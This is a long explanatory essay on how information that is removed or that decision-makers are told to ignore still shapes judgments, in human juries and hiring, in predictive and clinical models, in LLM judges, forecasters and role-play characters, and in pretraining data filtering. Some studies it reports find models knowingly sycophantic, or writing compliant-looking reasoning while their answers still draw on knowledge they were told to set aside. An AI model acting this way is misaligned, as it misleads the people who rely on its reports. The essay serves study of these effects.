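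The blinded copy read the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it went against them. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4.1 combined the copy's verdict with its own leaning, which already favoured the user. Under either explanation, some of the bias returns when the exposed model makes the final decision.

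Courts can find another juror or judge who hasn't heard the evidence, but that person will differ from the first in other ways too. A fresh copy of a model differs only in what it has read, and a developer can let it decide first and show it the rest later. This approach still depends on someone redacting the case properly, which the models in this experiment often failed to do. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, which may redact more reliably.

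### Earlier scores as anchors

AI judges often work in loops where one scores a draft, another model revises it, and a judge scores it again, sometimes with the old score still in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an old score anchors the AI judge, as the settlement demands anchored human judges.

Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition they received only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another they also received a note that described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had picked that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was always a fail and carried no information about the text. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting,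 192,000 in total.

The note lowered the average score with seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 with GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than several of the others, showed no reliable change. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

The models weren't told that the scores were random. Normally, a low score from an earlier judge is some evidence that a text is poor, so giving it a little weight is not irrational. The harm comes from treating a score as evidence when it isn't, as with the police who found their suspects by searching conviction files.

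Some of the effect may not be anchoring. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the note said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 with the full note. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made little difference, so the model seems to have reacted more to the text having failed before than to the specific number. The full note also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score.

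Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary.

| Prompt | Score without the note | Score with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step before scoring | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard prior scores and revision details | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

With the warning, higher prior scores no longer led to higher new ones for this summary. But the presence of the note still lowered its score by almost half a point. The warning raised the scores given with the note from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark, but it raised scores by about as much when there was no note to disregard. The increase therefore doesn't show that the warning made the model disregard the note.

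The warning worked better on 441 real messages that a company had checked for compliance with its rules. A human had given each message a correct label, and an older AI classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly. On those 219, GPT-4.1 got 76.3% right by itself, but only 68.5% when its prompt also presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict. With the warning, it got 74.4% right whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. The estimate is uncertain, and a loss of up to five points could remain.

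The classifier had mislabelled the other 222 messages, and GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. With the warning, those figures were 29.7% and 22.5%. So the warning helped GPT-4.1 correct errors, but it still corrected fewer when it saw the wrong label.

Other research on anchoring is also mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies. In a study of price negotiations, Takenami and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were less affected by anchors. Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models were still affected even when told to ignore the anchor.

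An instruction to disregard information can also have side effects. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool's description changed models' ratings of how unpleasant a task was. When the models were told to treat the relevant wording as cosmetic, Gemini and Grok were still affected by it, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

The warning about the incomplete record of internet standards restored more of what the judges had lost. Shah and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the warning named a specific, real defect, and the judges could see evidence that contradicted the record. In the wiretap experiment, too, mock jurors fully disregarded the phone call only when the judge told them what was wrong with the recording.

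### Simulated and true ignorance

In all of these experiments, the information to disregard was in the model's context. Researchers who test forecasting have the same problem with training data. The quickest way to test whether a model can predict events is to ask it about past ones, but its training data may include the outcomes. Some researchers therefore tell the model to use only information from before a certain date.

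Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, use the term "simulated ignorance" for telling a model to disregard what it knows. A model is in true ignorance if the event happened after its training data ends. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 were known before any of the models' training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known only after all of the models' training data had ended. They told the models to use no knowledge from after the start of 2023, when none of the questions had been settled.

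The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. If a model gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is (p − y)², so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction to simulate ignorance closed only 48% of the gap in the models' performance between the two sets of questions. If it had fully worked, the models would have done about equally well on both. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because election results appear in the training data far more often than company figures.

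The newer questions might simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked this in two ways. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, based on their predictions in the first two weeks of each question. That difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the gap of at least 0.064 that remained for the models.

The other check used questions settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know. This is good evidence that knowledge of the outcomes explains the gap, although it comes from two models and one quarter.

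Three of the nine models had extra training in reasoning, and they were worse at simulating ignorance. Their remaining gap was 0.086, against 0.064 for the other six. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed this (0.097 and 0.067).

Li and colleagues also checked the written reasoning for references to events after the cut-off date. They found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers, a trivial difference. Almost all the reasoning looked compliant, but the forecasts still benefited from information about later events. Li and colleagues suspect that training teaches reasoning models to build an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. A simpler possibility is that these three models retained more information about what had happened.

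The instruction closed 48% of the gap by making the models' forecasts worse, which could happen because they became vaguer or more cautious. The figure therefore doesn't mean that they came halfway to forecasting as if they didn't know. As with race and gender, an average can move closer to that of a model that really doesn't know while individual answers remain unlike that model's.

A blinded copy of the model does not help here, because it has the same training data, which includes the outcome. To rule out this exposure, researchers need either a model whose training data ends before the event or questions about events that happened after the training data ends. Li and colleagues recommend using later events.

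### How withdrawn information keeps its influence

According to the story model of jury decisions, a confession can change how jurors understand the evidence that follows it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) found a similar process inside language models. The researchers used 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." They measured how strongly the withdrawn day still influenced the model's answer, using texts in which Thursday was the day of a dinner as a comparison.

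A language model draws on earlier words as it processes each new one. In six models, the researchers blocked the answer from drawing directly on the withdrawn statement, but the answer still leaned toward Thursday, the withdrawn day. This effect disappeared when they also blocked all the text in between from drawing on that statement. The statement had therefore influenced the answer through the later words, including the correction itself. In three other models, the answer relied more on the withdrawn statement directly, and one model overcorrected, shifting its answer away from Thursday.

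This suggests that the timing of a deletion matters. If a developer deletes a fact before the model reads the file, the fact cannot influence how the model reads the rest. If the model has already written notes or a summary, those may still reflect the fact after the original sentence is deleted.

A model may also rely on information that it recognises as weak. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote in 48 decisions after seeing a passage that favoured or discouraged an action. In all 48, the model used the passage to support its recommendation, and in 25 it did so after noting a limitation of the passage. One model remarked that the passage showed a correlation and not a rule, then cited it as a reason to publish a document after a single proofread.

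### Characters and survey respondents

The best evidence that models can set information aside comes from role-play. In a computer game, a language model may speak for a character who knows less than the model has been told. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models scenes of this kind. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said. In other scenes, the character is too far away to hear.

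Each scene had a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counted how often a character mentioned the hidden fact and subtracted how often it mentioned the twin's fact, to allow for guessing. A score of 100 means that the character always used what it could not know. These are the scores when the companion asked directly what the speakers had said:

| Model | Character doesn't know the language | Character can't hear |
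|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 |
| Average of 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. The 11 smaller models averaged 67 and 72 across all of Zhang's questions. Most of them could correctly state what the character could hear or understand, so misreading the scene was rarely the problem.

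The commercial models reported the speech about 99% of the time when the character could understand it, so they were not just saying less. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell from 26 to 3 when Zhang let it reason for longer, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with reasoning models.

For some models, though, this restraint depended on details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. When Zhang changed the general instructions, character description, layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from about 0 to 13. The other four commercial models stayed at or near zero. Changing only the layout raised the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, from 0 to 62. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works in one format will work in another.

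Blinding the models worked better than any instruction. When Zhang gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, their average score in a wider set of scenes fell from 61 to zero, and they still used nearly everything the character was allowed to know. Models asked to filter the scene themselves also removed a lot of permitted information.

Most of Zhang's tests measure what a character *says*, and it may be easier to keep quiet about a fact than to avoid being influenced by it. Four of the open-weight models also had to choose between two places to search. Seeing the hidden fact raised the rate at which they chose the place it named by 49 to 63 points. Zhang did not give the commercial models this test.

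*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models' knowledge influences their judgments, using five recent commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, including people who have never heard of a product. Lee and colleagues collected obscure real products, ingredients and organisations and invented a similar-sounding twin for each. For example, they paired the food supplement psyllium husk with the invented "Psyllyer humb". The models played ordinary people and rated each item from 1 to 7.

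In one version, the prompt said the simulated person had never heard of the item. Across 192 questions put to two of the models, the simulated people never claimed to know it. But all five models rated real items with a good record higher than their invented twins, by 0.32 points on average.

For real items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, but it combined two opposite effects. Real items scored 0.36 points lower than their twins when the question concerned a known hazard, such as the safety of a household chemical, and 0.44 points higher when it concerned a company or organisation, possibly because the name seemed familiar. Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the results, so it needs confirming.

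The effects are fairly small. For scale, when the models played experts free to use their knowledge, they rated items with a good record at least 2.8 points above those with a bad one. The models were also not compared with people, and someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to something called Psyllyer humb. Even so, the results suggest that a current model can consistently deny knowing something while its ratings still reflect a little of that knowledge.

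### Tests with inadmissible evidence

A literature search found no experiment that showed a language model legally inadmissible evidence, told the model to disregard it, and compared its verdicts with those the same model reached without seeing the evidence.

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) is the paper closest to this question. It is based on *Bruton v. United States* (1968), which made an exception to the presumption that jurors follow instructions. Two men were tried together, and the jury heard one man's confession, which named the other. The Supreme Court held that telling the jury to disregard the confession when deciding the other man's case was not enough to protect him.

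Harrington and Stillwell showed models and about 1,200 people a confession in one of four forms, including "Me and William committed the robbery" and a version with "the other person" in place of the name. They asked both groups to rate from 0 to 10 how much it increased the chance of finding William guilty. On average, GPT-4.1's ratings closely matched the human ones, Claude Sonnet 4's were 2.3 points lower, and Gemini 2.5's were 0.8 points higher. But they did not tell either group to disregard the confession, so the study measures how damaging it seemed, not whether an instruction could remove its effect.

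Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, tested three older models on a sexual-assault case in which the defendant faced either one allegation or five. Like human mock jurors, the models judged guilt more likely with five. Courts often restrict evidence of additional allegations, but the study did not test whether telling the models to ignore it changed their judgments. Other work on AI jurors addresses different questions, such as how a defendant's statement changes the severity of simulated jurors' verdicts (*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 2026).

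The missing experiment would be easy to run. A model would decide each case under four conditions: without the evidence, with the evidence, with the evidence and an instruction to disregard it, and with the instruction but no evidence. The last condition would avoid the weakness in Christian and Mazor's comparison. The evidence should cover both accuracy-based and policy-based exclusion, since mock jurors treated the two so differently in the wiretap experiment. The cases would have to be invented or very recent, because a model might remember the outcome of a famous one. Since the same model could decide every version many times, researchers would not have to worry about chance differences between groups, as they did in the experiments on judges.

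## When does removing an input make a predictive model better or worse?

A language model told to ignore an applicant's race has still read that information. Developers of simpler predictive models, which estimate an outcome such as whether a borrower will repay a loan from a fixed list of inputs, can avoid this problem by deleting an input before training. The model can then never use that input directly.

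Removing an input can still make the model worse. Whether it does depends largely on whether the input's link to the outcome will hold when the model is in use, and on what the model will rely on instead.

### A driving model that sees too much

An input can predict the right answer perfectly in training and still make the model perform worse in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two imaginary models that learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. One gets the driver's full view, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard masked. Both closely match the human's actions in training, but only the model with the masked view drives well on the road, because the model with the full view has learned to brake when the light is on.

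In the recordings, the light comes on because the human has braked, perhaps for a pedestrian. When the model is driving, no human presses the pedal, so the light stays off until the model brakes. But the model brakes only if the light is already on, so it never starts braking.

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training, but that test would not reveal this fault, because those examples come from the same human's driving and the light and the braking still go together in them. The masked model might even score worse, because it has lost an excellent predictor.

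De Haan and colleagues produced the same fault in five simple control tasks and video games by showing the model the previous action. In Pong, for example, they printed a number on the screen to show the last move. Players often repeat their last move, so copying it predicts the recordings well. The Pong model that saw the number matched new recordings better than the model that didn't, but it scored worse when it played. Across the five tasks, models that saw the previous action needed many more recordings to catch up, or never did.

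In a more realistic case, Dequan Wang and colleagues trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but it drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

A car's recent path also contains useful information, such as its speed, which is lost if the path is deleted. De Haan and colleagues looked for a way to mask only the harmful inputs. They trained one network with random combinations of inputs masked, let it act with different combinations masked, and kept the combination that scored best. In the two simplest tasks, this method found the right inputs within tens of attempts. They could not have identified those inputs from the recordings alone, where every input that predicts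 the human's actions looks equally good.

Researchers have since tried other ways to choose which inputs to remove. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had tested simplified settings with a misleading input added on purpose. Its method needs no trial runs but deals only with models that copy their previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary a task's starting state to find out which inputs to mask. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that the human uses, but they demonstrate the method only on two simple simulated machines.

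The problem was still unsolved in November 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of it has needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work on another form. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do in the situations the model gets into, which is expensive. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame the feedback between a model's actions and what it sees next. The practical lesson for the brake light is the same under either account, because the light is no longer linked to pedestrians in the same way once the model is driving.

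### Proxies

Masking the dashboard works because the rest of the image doesn't reveal whether the light is on. Race and sex are harder to hide because a neighbourhood, a shopping history or a first name can act as a proxy, a permitted input that partly reveals a hidden one.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call ignoring protected characteristics "fairness through blindness" and explain why it fails. They cite an informal study which found that the sexual orientation of a man's male friends on Facebook could predict his own. Deleting what he says about himself would therefore not hide his orientation. A company may not know that its data contain such a signal. Redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white, used location as a proxy long before companies had this much data.

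A model can use a proxy without anyone intending it to. If race predicts the outcome and a developer removes race from the inputs, training gives more weight to the remaining inputs that correlate with it.

*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that court tools for predicting reoffending omit race but typically use age, and that Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones. A tool that rates young people as riskier will therefore tend to give Black defendants higher scores. Deleting age as well would reduce that difference, but it would also remove whatever information age provides about reoffending. The tools omit gender too. If women reoffend less often than men with similar records, a tool that treats them alike will overestimate the women's risk.

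Dwork and colleagues propose a rule that uses the sensitive characteristic instead of hiding it. Someone first decides how different any two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system may then treat them only as differently as that distance allows:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to each outcome for x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Setting the distances is the hard part, as Dwork and colleagues admit. To compare people from different groups, someone must judge what the same record means in each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

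### An admissions example

Suppose a college admits applicants who have more than a 65% chance of graduating. Among applicants with a particular test score, groups A and B are equally large, but 50% of group A graduate and 70% of group B do. This could happen if people in group B went to worse schools and so needed more ability to reach the same score.

A rule that uses only the score assigns everyone a 60% chance and rejects them all, while a rule that also uses the group accepts everyone in B and nobody in A.

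Now suppose the rule's inputs include where people live but not their group. Eighty percent of group B and 20% of group A live in the south of the city, and within each group, southerners and northerners are equally likely to graduate. Overall, 66% of southerners and 54% of northerners then graduate, so the rule accepts the southerners.

| What the rule sees | Accepted from 100 in A | Accepted from 100 in B | Graduates |
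|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score and neighbourhood | 20 | 80 | 66 |
| Score and group | 0 | 100 | 70 |

The rule that uses neighbourhoods does not use group, yet it accepts four times as many people from B as from A. It is also less accurate than the rule that uses group, because it accepts 20 people from A with a 50% chance and rejects 20 from B with a 70% chance.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that blinding algorithms to race is misguided, because a preference for fairness should change only how someone uses an estimate, never how they make it. A college that wants more students from one group can set a lower threshold for that group and still use accurate estimates to pick the applicants most likely to succeed. In the paper's college admissions example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

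That result depends on the facts of the case. If A is the disadvantaged group, the informed rule in the example excludes all its members with that score. The American Educational Research Association similarly warns in *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* that colleges might turn minority applicants away because earlier students of the same race did less well.

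Kleinberg and colleagues would remedy this by setting a lower threshold for A. But the US Supreme Court effectively ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, so an American college can't openly do that. The proposal to estimate first and correct for fairness afterwards is much weaker where the law forbids the correction.

### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors have been removing race from their formulas, partly because of how it affected patients with kidney disease. A standard formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the justification was a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, which affects the test. The adjustment turned a result of 18 into about 21. American patients can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant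 at 20 or below, so the adjustment could keep a sick person off the waiting list.

In 2020 Darshali Vyas and colleagues urged doctors to reconsider using race in risk assessment generally, warning that many adjustments may steer attention and resources towards white patients. Using race also means asking about it. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor recalls finishing a careful visit and then seeing an on-screen prompt, "Black, White, or other?", before the computer would calculate the patient's risk of heart disease.

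But removing race can hide a real difference in how other inputs relate to the outcome. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest white. They built two models to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years, one with race as an input and one without.

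A family history of the disease normally suggests a higher risk. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often than white participants, but they reported a family history less often (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know (7.2% vs. 4.4%). Poor family history records are common. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covers 522,105 primary-care patients, also found differences by race, ethnicity and language.

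In the model without race, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for every participant. When Zink and colleagues added race, a reported family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02, practically no effect, for Black participants. Among participants with no known family history, the model with race gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

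Adding race hardly improved the model's overall ranking. Its AUC, the chance that it ranked a random person who got cancer above a random person who didn't, rose from 0.606 to 0.613 (p = 0.057). But the Black share of the half of participants ranked as higher risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so a screening programme that used the model without race would have reached fewer Black people.

Zink and colleagues call under-reporting an important reason for these results, but it can't explain much by itself. If Black participants really had affected relatives as often as white participants, fewer than 3% of those who reported no history would have a hidden one. That is too few to raise the group's risk noticeably, so the people who did report a history should still have a clearly higher risk. Mistaken reports may have contributed, and so may chance, since the 1.02 has a 95% interval from 0.75 to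 1.34. Only 6.7% of all participants reported a family history, so most of the change in who counted as high-risk probably came from the general adjustment of 1.38.

How long the adjustment stays correct depends on the reason for it. If it makes up for bad records, it will become wrong when hospitals improve the records.

Later work found a larger effect in breast cancer. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race and ethnicity from a model used to decide how often to screen. Their data covered 931,186 women. Among those screened yearly, the model without race and ethnicity predicted 39% too few advanced cancers in Black women and 28% too many in Asian women.

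| Women screened yearly | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black women who developed advanced cancer: rated intermediate or high risk | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women who developed advanced cancer: rated intermediate or high risk | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| All Black women: rated intermediate or high risk | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| All Asian women: rated intermediate or high risk | 3.4% | 10.2% |

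The model with race finds more of the dangerous cancers in Black women, but it also recommends extra scans for many more Black women who will never need them. The models with and without race ranked the women within each group about equally well, and removing race mostly moved whole groups up or down relative to the cut-off. The model with race also predicted the number of cancers in every group almost perfectly. This suggests that the researchers tested it on the same data they had fitted it to, which would overstate its accuracy.

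*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar pattern for diabetes, where a model without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients.

### How much do the errors matter?

A wrong risk estimate does harm only if it changes a decision. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models without race gave badly wrong estimates for some groups, but at least 95% of people would have received the same recommendation with or without race in the model.

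Most of the others had risks near the cut-off, where a mistake does little harm. Suppose doctors offer statins to patients whose risk of heart disease is above 7.5%, because they judge that the benefits and burdens balance at that level. If treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease has a benefit of 1, then treating someone with risk r has an expected value of r − 0.075. If a patient's true risk is 8% but the blind model predicts 7%, the patient misses a treatment with an expected value of 0.005.

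By this measure, adding race to the heart-disease model gained 2.0 units per 10,000 people, while the blind model had already gained 388 compared with treating nobody. Coots and colleagues assumed the models with race were correct and made the blind models by averaging over race. A blind model built from scratch could use other inputs that correlate with race, so the true gain from including race may be even smaller.

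Using race matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, using race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients, on top of the 533 from the race-blind model. The cut-off would then be a risk of about 12%, and a person just below it would miss out on a treatment with a substantial expected benefit.

The case for leaving race out is strongest where everyone who would benefit can be treated. The gain in accuracy from including race is then small, and a doctor may reasonably give it up to avoid encouraging the idea that races differ biologically. The case is weaker where a score decides who gets an organ or a scarce appointment, although a bad adjustment for race also does the most damage there, as it did in the kidney formula.

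*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) defends including race with a simpler argument. Prediction needs only a statistical association, so it doesn't matter that race is a social category or that nobody knows why it predicts disease. This is right as long as the association lasts and the model is predicting the right thing. The brake light was strongly associated with braking, but that wasn't enough to make it a good input.

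In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, including race made a model of emergency admissions miss more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom the hospital admitted. That alone doesn't prove that including race was a mistake, because including it also made the breast-cancer model miss more cancers in Asian women. The bigger problem is that the emergency model was trained on staff decisions, which may be the wrong thing to predict. If staff admitted too few Black patients in the past, a model given each patient's race could predict those decisions more accurately by repeating the error.

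### Removing an input that really is misleading

Removing an input can make a model less accurate even when the input is misleading. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show how this can happen when a model has too few examples to learn from.

In a version of their example, the right answer is always 2a + 2b. A third input, s, equals a + kb for some fixed number k, so it adds no information to a and b. The model sees one training example, with a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and the answer 2. Many rules fit that example, and the model picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

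- Without s, the model predicts 2a. It gives b no weight because it has never seen b vary.
- With s, it predicts a + s, because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2². Since s is a + kb, this amounts to predicting 2a + kb.

If k is 2, the model with the misleading input is exactly right. If k is −2, its error on b is twice what it would be if it ignored b. Keeping s helps whenever k is between 0 and 4. Keeping s makes no difference for people whose b is zero, which is why removing an input can affect groups so unequally.

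Khani and Liang then trained models on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether each person was wearing lipstick. The misleading input was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
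| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one point but greatly improved accuracy for the few people who wore earrings without lipstick. Which model is better depends on how common each group is among the people it will be used on. If the four groups were equally common, the model without the earrings input would be more accurate, at about 78% versus 73%.

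The effect was larger in a test on abusive comments, where Khani and Liang removed words for groups of people. For comments containing the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 on abusive ones. The model had been treating the word as a sign of abuse, so without it the model flagged fewer harmless comments but also missed insults that depended on the word.

Removing one misleading input can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a model that predicts whether someone in a photograph is wearing lipstick, the model became more dependent on earrings. The share of photographs it classified correctly regardless of the value entered for earrings fell slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

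In another of their tests, accuracy fell less when the model had more training examples, because it had to guess less. Adding recordings fixes the driving models less reliably, because the misleading link is present in every recording.

Khani and Liang also found a way to keep most of the benefit of an input without using it in the final model. They used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 new photographs, then trained a second model without that input on both those labels and the original ones. The second model was 83.2% accurate overall and 58.7% accurate for people who wore only earrings.

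### What employers put in its place

People also guess at information they aren't given. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect.

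When employers could ask about criminal records, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a callback. But among employers that had to drop the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Agan and Starr favor the explanation that employers used race as a proxy for the hidden record and overestimated how well it predicts one. The law made it harder for employers to reject people because of a record, but it also took away Black applicants' chance to show that they didn't have one.

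Hiding race itself would block that proxy. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, describes a similar experiment in which the French public employment service randomly assigned firms to receive ordinary or anonymous résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were *less* likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

One explanation is that firms that knew a candidate's background made allowances for weak points in the résumé, much as a college might read the same test score differently for group B. Firms that received anonymous résumés couldn't do this. The firms had also volunteered for the experiment, and Behaghel and colleagues think that firms well disposed towards minority candidates were more likely to volunteer. Hiding names could easily have the opposite effect at a firm that rejects applications with foreign-sounding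 names.

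## What happens when facts are left out of an AI's training data?

Removing a subject such as virology from training data is harder than deleting a candidate's name from a résumé, because a language model learns about the subject from many thousands of documents that also cover other things. To keep the subject out, a developer has to find those documents before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

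Developers who leave facts out of training data usually want to prevent misuse, such as someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon. This is policy-based exclusion, because the aim is not to make the model's answers more accurate. The answers still become less accurate if harmless knowledge is lost along with the hazardous knowledge.

### How a filter works

A filter scores each document and removes those that score above a threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats. They searched about 410 million web documents for 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and flagged the 8.4% that contained at least two. They could then use a classifier, a small language model they had trained on labelled examples, to identify which flagged documents were harmless and keep them. Because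 the classifier processed only flagged documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

A lower threshold lets fewer hazardous documents through but removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. In one test, their word list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless documents in that test were harder to classify than ordinary web pages, since many were scientific papers or pages the list had already flagged. They also set the classifier's threshold low, at a score of about 1%. The harmless documents still removed after the classifier's check included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about hiding how a piece of software works.

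A classifier that does well in testing can fail on real data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compare six ways Anthropic tried to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

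A training-data filter removes whatever its designer labels as unwanted. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) therefore argues that filtering methods could also be used for political censorship, though it does not test this with an experiment.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In one version of the test, the prompt listed four possible answers. In the other, it contained only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

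| Filter | Hazard-related questions, answers shown | Hazard-related questions, answers not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

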